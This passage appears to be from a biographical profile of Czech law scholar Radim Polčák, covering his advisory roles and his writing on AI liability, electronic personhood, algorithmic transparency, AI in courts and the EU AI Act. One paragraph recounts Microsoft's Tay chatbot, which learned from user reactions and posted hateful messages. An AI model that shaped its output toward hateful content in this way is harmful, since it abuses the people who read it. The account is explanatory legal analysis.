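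The six months fell at an important time for both subjects. The European Parliament had asked the Commission in February 2017 to propose civil law rules on robotics. The Commission published its strategy on artificial intelligence in April 2018, and the GDPR began to apply that May. Polčák could therefore comment on the Commission's plans while it was making them, but no published document connects a particular passage or proposal with his advice.

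He had already worked on several studies for the Commission as a national rapporteur, the expert who explains one country's law to a comparative project. They covered cloud service agreements, privacy in electronic communications and the movement of data across borders. He was also the Czech coordinator of an EU project that trained people in the judicial system in the new data protection rules.

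Polčák belonged to the Digital Team of the Czech Republic from 2022 to 2024. The team advised Ivan Bartoš of the Pirate Party, then Deputy Prime Minister for digitisation. Since 2024 Polčák has been on a panel that advises the head of the Czech Telecommunication Office on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. The Act keeps the knowledge test for provider liability that he discussed in his 2012 book.

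Both bodies were advisory, and his CV lists his membership but no recommendations he made. The same applies to his earlier places on the government's expert committee for cloud services and on a committee of its human rights council. In 2025 he joined a group on the social sciences and humanities under the government's research council. Since 2022 he has also been on the supervisory board of CESNET, which runs the Czech academic computer network, though that role is more about oversight than advising the state.

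### International organisations

Polčák has been the Czech national expert at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence since 2022. Governments founded the partnership in 2020 to bring officials and researchers together on AI policy, and in 2024 it merged its work with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The post gives him access to international discussions but no power to commit Czechia to anything.

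Since 2010 he has also led the Institute's observer delegations to UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that prepares model laws and conventions on international trade. Observers can follow the drafting and speak, but the member states decide on the text. His colleague Pavel Loutocký has regularly attended selected working groups since 2012, according to Wolters Kluwer. Polčák used to lead similar delegations to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, whose work includes cybercrime. Wolters Kluwer still described that role as current in 2024, but the July 2026 CV lists it as past.

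Polčák had a stronger position at the European Law Institute, an independent body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers that proposes improvements to European law. Myška writes that Polčák was there when it began, and he has been a founding fellow since 2011. He sat on its council until 2015 and is now an ordinary fellow. In 2019 he joined a project team on access to digital assets, which probably gave him more chance to shape a text than the council did.

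Since 2017 he has also been on the advisory committee for the *Principles for a Data Economy*, which the Institute prepared with the American Law Institute. The Principles recommend that people who helped generate data have certain rights, such as access. This goes further than Polčák's 2016 article, which left such rights to statute or contract. Polčák did not write the Principles and may not have agreed with every part.

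### Paid advice and noyb

Some of his advice was paid work. An earlier version of his CV, Masarykova univerzita's *Curriculum Vitae*, has a section called "contracted expert advising" with 16 entries from 2015 to 2018. Each entry gives the client, year and subject, but not the fee. The newer CV omits this section.

The public clients included Military Intelligence, which he advised on cyber-defence in 2016 and 2018. In 2016, after the first cybersecurity act had come into force, he was still advising the National Security Authority, now on the first NIS Directive. Myška confirms that the Institute gave expert advice to both agencies. The City of Prague, the State Land Office, a cancer hospital in Brno and, in 2018, the Pirate Party's deputies paid for advice on buying or organising information technology.

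His private clients came mostly from energy and law. He advised the power company ČEZ on electricity distribution rights in 2015 and on personal data in 2018. E.ON, the accountancy firm EY and the law firm ROWAN Legal asked him about digital documents, and other clients asked about state aid for renewable energy. He also teaches energy law. He advised both public authorities and companies on regulation in the same years, sometimes in neighbouring fields, though this does not show a conflict of interest in any particular case.

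Since 2023 Polčák has also been a voting member of noyb, the Vienna privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. The group brings complaints and lawsuits against companies that it believes have broken the GDPR. Membership does not give him a role in its cases. Polčák is a critic of data protection law, and noyb is also dissatisfied with how that law works, mainly because enforcement is weak.

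## What does he say about artificial intelligence and the law?

Polčák writes about artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a problem of responsibility and proof. An autonomous system is a machine or program whose individual actions no person decides. When one injures someone or refuses someone a loan, it can be hard to say who is responsible, and harder for a court to find out what went wrong.

### Why learning machines are different

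The 2024 edition of the textbook *Právo informačních technologií* has a chapter, *Umělá inteligence* ("Artificial Intelligence"), that explains the technology for lawyers. The book has several authors, so the chapter may not be entirely Polčák's, but its main example comes from one of his articles.

In machine learning, the programmer writes instructions for learning a task instead of instructions for doing it, as in an ordinary program. The system then uses data to produce its own operating code, which consists of settings for an enormous number of variables. The chapter compares the result with the neurons in a human brain. Outsiders can observe the activity but cannot work out how a stimulus leads to a response, so even the designers cannot explain why the system does what it does.

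The chapter's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016. To write popular tweets, Tay learned from those that attracted the most followers, shares and replies, and kept adjusting to the reactions to its own. It soon posted many hateful messages. Microsoft took it offline, tried to repair it, and switched it off for good when it came back worse. According to the chapter, Tay would have come across as a distinguished philologist if Twitter users had preferred well-written posts about classical Greek philosophy.

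The chapter concludes that the programmer in no way caused the difference between these two outcomes. This is too generous to Microsoft. People there chose Twitter as the data source and popularity as the goal, and they could have expected some users to feed the bot abuse on purpose. The law can hold someone responsible for such choices even if nobody can explain a particular tweet.

### Who answers for the harm?

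Civil law already covers harm from things that act without instructions, such as animals and some machines. The chapter accepts that these parallels are tempting, but notes that people get a dog for its company and a car to drive it, whereas they get a robot lawnmower so that it will work while they are away or not paying attention.

If such a mower leaves an unfenced garden and cuts a passer-by's foot, section 2937 of the Czech Civil Code applies, because the thing caused harm by itself. The person who should have been supervising the mower pays, or the owner if there is no such person. The owner can avoid paying by proving proper supervision, but it is unclear what that means for a machine people buy so that they don't have to supervise it. An owner who marked out the lawn and followed the manual probably has a good defence. A pet dog's owner would be worse off, because section 2933 makes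 the owner pay even if the animal ran away while someone else was minding it.

The passer-by can also claim from the manufacturer under section 2939, without proving fault. But the rules that Czech law took from the EU's 1985 product liability directive require the injured person to prove that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the mower learned its route by itself, proving this could require the explanation that its designers cannot give.

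Polčák considered whether autonomous systems need special liability legislation in *Odpovědnost umělé inteligence a informační útvary bez právní subjektivity* (2018), which he titled in English "Liability of AI and information trusts". The subject was topical, and the Czech Bar Association's journal, Bulletin advokacie, printed at least two other articles on robots or intelligent machines that year, according to its annual index, *Obsah ročníku 2018* (2019). A study for the Czech government office, Úřad vlády ČR (2018), considered possible legal categories for AI, including a thing, a product, a service and a computer virus.

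The Czech title literally refers to "information entities without legal personality", which Polčák identifies in his keywords as data trusts. In a data trust, a trustee manages data for the benefit of others. The closest equivalent in the Civil Code is the trust fund (*svěřenský fond*). Once the founder sets property aside in the fund, it does not belong to the founder, the trustee or the beneficiary, but the trustee exercises the owner's rights on the fund's account. A data trust fits Polčák's view that nobody can own information, since a trustee can decide how others use data without owning them. The trust fund also shows that Czech law can set assets aside for a purpose without creating a new legal person. In principle, a similar fund could hold money for people injured by autonomous machines.

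Polčák thinks that wholly new phenomena requiring legislation are very rare, and that lawyers mostly have to decide which existing category fits the facts. His article on unlawful conduct and damage online, in Bulletin advokacie (2021), begins with a case from Shanghai. Qiu Chengwei won a magic sword in an online game and lent it to a friend, who sold it for 7,200 yuan. The police turned Qiu away because a virtual sword was not real property, and Qiu then killed the friend. Polčák argues that the loss was real and that Czech law could deal with it as a matter of Qiu's contract with the game's operator, because the sword is not a thing that anyone owns.

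In the same article he uses control to decide who is responsible for a transaction on an internet platform. eBay does not determine what people sell or at what price, so the EU Court of Justice treated it as an intermediary. Uber gives its drivers fairly detailed instructions and penalises them for disobeying, so the court treated it as a transport company. Polčák applies this test only to platforms. Applied to the mower, it would suggest that the manufacturer is responsible if it controls the software and its updates, and that the owner is responsible for choosing to use the mower in an unfenced garden.

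### Should a machine be a legal person?

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for the damage they cause. The textbook chapter praises this resolution and says, "without irony", that some members of the Parliament and their assistants understand the subject unusually deeply.

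Alžběta Krausová of the Czech Academy of Sciences defended the idea at a Prague conference that year. According to epravo.cz, she wanted the EU to separate the robot as a product from the software that determines its behaviour, and to create the status of electronic person. Makers and operators would pay into an insurance fund covering the robot's whole life cycle. Jan Zibner, then a doctoral student at Polčák's Institute, examined the conditions for giving AI legal personality in a 2018 article. He compared AI with companies, which the law also creates, yet which hold rights.

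The best argument for electronic persons is practical. The passer-by could sue one defendant without having to find out whether the owner, the manufacturer, the programmer or the supplier of the data was to blame. But a mower has no money, so this helps only if someone pays into a fund or buys insurance. Either could compensate the passer-by without making the mower a legal person, just as compulsory motor insurance already compensates people hit by cars.

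*K otázce subjektivity autonomních systémů* (2021) ("On the question of the subjectivity of autonomous systems") uses legal theory to consider whether autonomous systems could be legal persons. Polčák begins with the dispute between Engliš and Kelsen over purpose, which he had earlier used to explain why computer code is a norm. On Engliš's view, a mower has a purpose only because a person wanted short grass, which gives little support to treating it as a person. For Kelsen, a legal person is just a point to which the law attaches rights and duties, so a legislature could give a mower legal personality, and the only question is whether that would be useful. Polčák does not commit to either answer in the chapter's abstract.

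EU law has since turned to product liability. A new directive, adopted in October 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. The passer-by may therefore not have to explain the mower's code, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

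The textbook treated a second proposal, a directive on AI liability, as one of the two main European instruments in the field. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025, so claims against the owner or user of an autonomous machine still depend largely on national rules such as section 2937.

### How could anyone check an algorithm?

*Procedural and Institutional Backing of Transparency in Algorithmic Processing of Rights* (Polčák, 2019) deals with decisions rather than harm. Polčák starts from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller's view that officials' actions must match the rules they declare. He calls a right "virtual" if nobody can enforce it, and gives two examples of how this happens.

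The first is cyberstalking, which prosecutors can hardly prove without traffic data, the records of when and how people communicated. If the police had no access to these records, cyberstalking would still be a crime, but no case would reach a court. The second is Google Street View, where the procedure existed but the institution was unable to use it. The Street View camera cars also collected data from private Wi-Fi networks. The Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, had the power to investigate, but Google refused to hand over the data. The regulator could prove only that the cars had collected data from unsecured networks, and it fined Google $25,000 for obstruction. Polčák doubts that more pressure would have helped, because Google could have delivered a huge mass of raw binary data or said that it had deleted everything.

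He sees both problems in algorithms that decide about people's rights. The law can require a human to review an individual decision, or it can require transparency about the algorithm as a whole. He concentrates on transparency. The GDPR gives people a right to know the logic of automated processing, but Polčák argues that this right is only a general principle, because nobody can tell what a person may claim under it.

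Polčák gives the example of a person whose loan application an algorithm has rejected. If the lender only has to list the factors that the algorithm considers, the applicant cannot tell whether it discriminates. Copyright and trade secrets make it unlikely that the lender would have to hand over the code, and most applicants could not understand it or use it to check an explanation. The applicant could instead be allowed to test the algorithm with different inputs and reconstruct how it works, but Polčák says that this would take "an army of boffins" and a supercomputer. If the algorithm was produced by machine learning, he thinks that even these experts could not read it.

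The EU Court of Justice has since defined the right more clearly. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it has to give the material to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling supports Polčák's objection to handing over code, but it also gives the right more substance than he thought it had in 2019.

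He also makes discrimination sound harder to prove than it sometimes is. A regulator that can submit thousands of invented loan applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, can show unequal treatment without knowing how the algorithm works. An individual applicant can't do this, so Polčák's point about institutions still holds.

### The Stibbons model

Polčák draws on Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy novels for a way to supervise black boxes. Hex is a computer powered by ants, and even its creator, Ponder Stibbons, does not know exactly what happens inside it. Stibbons still has the authority to declare Hex faulty and repair it, and he gives no reasons because nobody would understand them. People trust him because of his intelligence, experience and character, and believe he can sense when the results are wrong.

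Polčák does not want to copy this in full. The makers of real systems are not always as available or as capable as Stibbons, and the rule of law requires at least some explanation of what is being done to the machine and why. But he thinks the law will inevitably adopt part of the model. People with technical competence should help check and correct algorithms even if they hold no official post. He points to cybersecurity and data protection, where the state already sets the required result and leaves service providers to write the detailed rules.

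His second, more controversial proposal is that the law will have to accept some findings against an algorithm without a complete logical explanation. He compares this with security warnings about telecommunications equipment, where an agency may have good grounds for concern but cannot point to a particular chip or line of code. He names no manufacturer, but the Czech cybersecurity agency had issued such a warning about Huawei and ZTE in December 2018. Polčák himself calls the limited scope for reviewing such decisions "highly problematic". One could object that code is a series of simple instructions, so a court should be able to say exactly what is wrong with it.

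Neither proposal is a finished safeguard. The article ends with two tasks for researchers, which are to formulate more specific procedural rights and to find out how far different legal systems could accept incomplete reasons. Under the Stibbons model, the people who understand a system best often work for the company that sells it, and Polčák's article does not explain how to keep them independent. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has the same problem because it lets the providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

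### What can judges leave to AI?

In *Umělá inteligence v justici* (2024) ("Artificial intelligence in justice"), written for the judges' magazine *Soudce*, Polčák compares predictive and generative AI with the online services of the 1990s, because people know what the technology is like and have some experience of it but cannot yet predict which uses will last. He warns judges not to dismiss the subject by assuming that they will all have retired before it reaches the courts. He says courts already have to deal with some of it, including the detection of deepfakes and disputes over authorship.

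The article's abstract does not specify which tasks judges may delegate and which they must do themselves. Polčák returned to the subject that year in a chapter on case law, *Zpracování judikatury prostřednictvím informačních technologií* (2024), which discusses how judges might use both kinds of tool. A prediction based on how similar cases ended may help a judge notice an inconsistency, but it is not a reason for a judgment. Given what he writes about unexplainable systems, a judge who simply adopted such a prediction could not tell the losing party why it had lost.

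His 2009 argument against machine judges needs some revision. It assumed that machines need exact rules, but learning systems work with probabilities and ordinary language, so that obstacle is much smaller now. The lack of an explanation is a more serious obstacle.

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, but not if they only do administrative work. According to its preamble, the final decision must remain a human activity.

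Polčák's other recent work also deals mostly with legal practice. Masaryk University lists publications from 2023 and 2024 on AI in public administration, the certification of AI systems, the pressure AI puts on lawyers, and the reliability of electronic evidence in the age of deepfakes. In 2025 he gave an invited lecture, *Etika umělé inteligence v trestní justici a ontologie právních fenoménů* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence in criminal justice and the ontology of legal phenomena"). None of these titles refers to catastrophic risk or to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

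### The AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring and, with exceptions for health and safety, recognising people's emotions at work or school. High-risk systems, for instance in recruitment or credit scoring, must meet strict requirements before they go on the market. Most other systems are subject to few or no requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can serve many uses, and systems that talk to people or generate content.

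The textbook chapter describes the same structure by how it affects who can take part. The lightest duties are "inclusive" because practically anyone can meet them, the high-risk rules are "exclusive" because they keep out those who cannot comply, and the bans are "restrictive". This scheme survived from the Commission's first draft in 2021, but the arrival of ChatGPT made the final text much more complicated. The chapter dates that arrival to autumn 2021, a year too early.

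Critics of the draft argued that the law should regulate only dangerous uses of AI, because AI, unlike nuclear technology, is not dangerous in itself. The chapter describes how an international group of five experts reviewed the draft for a Czech research project. Only one of them raised this objection, which surprised those who had expected it to be a main point of dispute. The others did not object, mainly because the draft imposed so few duties on low-risk systems. The chapter concludes that the final Act proved both sides right, which is fair, since the Act defines its subject as a technology but attaches most of its duties to particular uses.

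The chapter expresses less confidence that legislation can solve the underlying problems. It contrasts Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission, which relied mainly on investment and economic incentives, with Ursula von der Leyen's, which relied more on legislation. It praises the Juncker Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 as pragmatic and in places visionary, but criticises it for ignoring copyright as an obstacle to obtaining training data. Polčák advised the Commission on robotics until the month before the strategy appeared, so the book's assessment is not entirely an outsider's.

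By July 2026 his criticism was mostly about timing. According to e15's summary of its interview with him, the Act took effect too early and was being amended before it had applied. This is true of its most demanding part, the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

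The criticism is not true of the whole Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its bans had applied since February 2025 and its duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025. The delay also doesn't prove that the law came too early, since the standards could have been finished sooner. Still, the criticism fits Polčák's long-held view that law should follow technology.

According to the summary, he also expects large technology firms to adapt to the rules, with plenty of exceptions. These exceptions could be firms that fail to comply or exemptions from the rules. He thinks the firms will pay attention because the Act is an EU regulation, telling e15 that "if it were only Czech law, nobody would talk to us". The interview appeared a month before the start of the duty to label AI-generated content.

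An EU regulation binds companies directly, without a national law repeating its content. But each member state still has to appoint authorities to supervise the Act and set penalties for breaking it. Those authorities will need people who can examine a complex system and recognise when something is wrong with it, which is the problem Polčák described in 2019.
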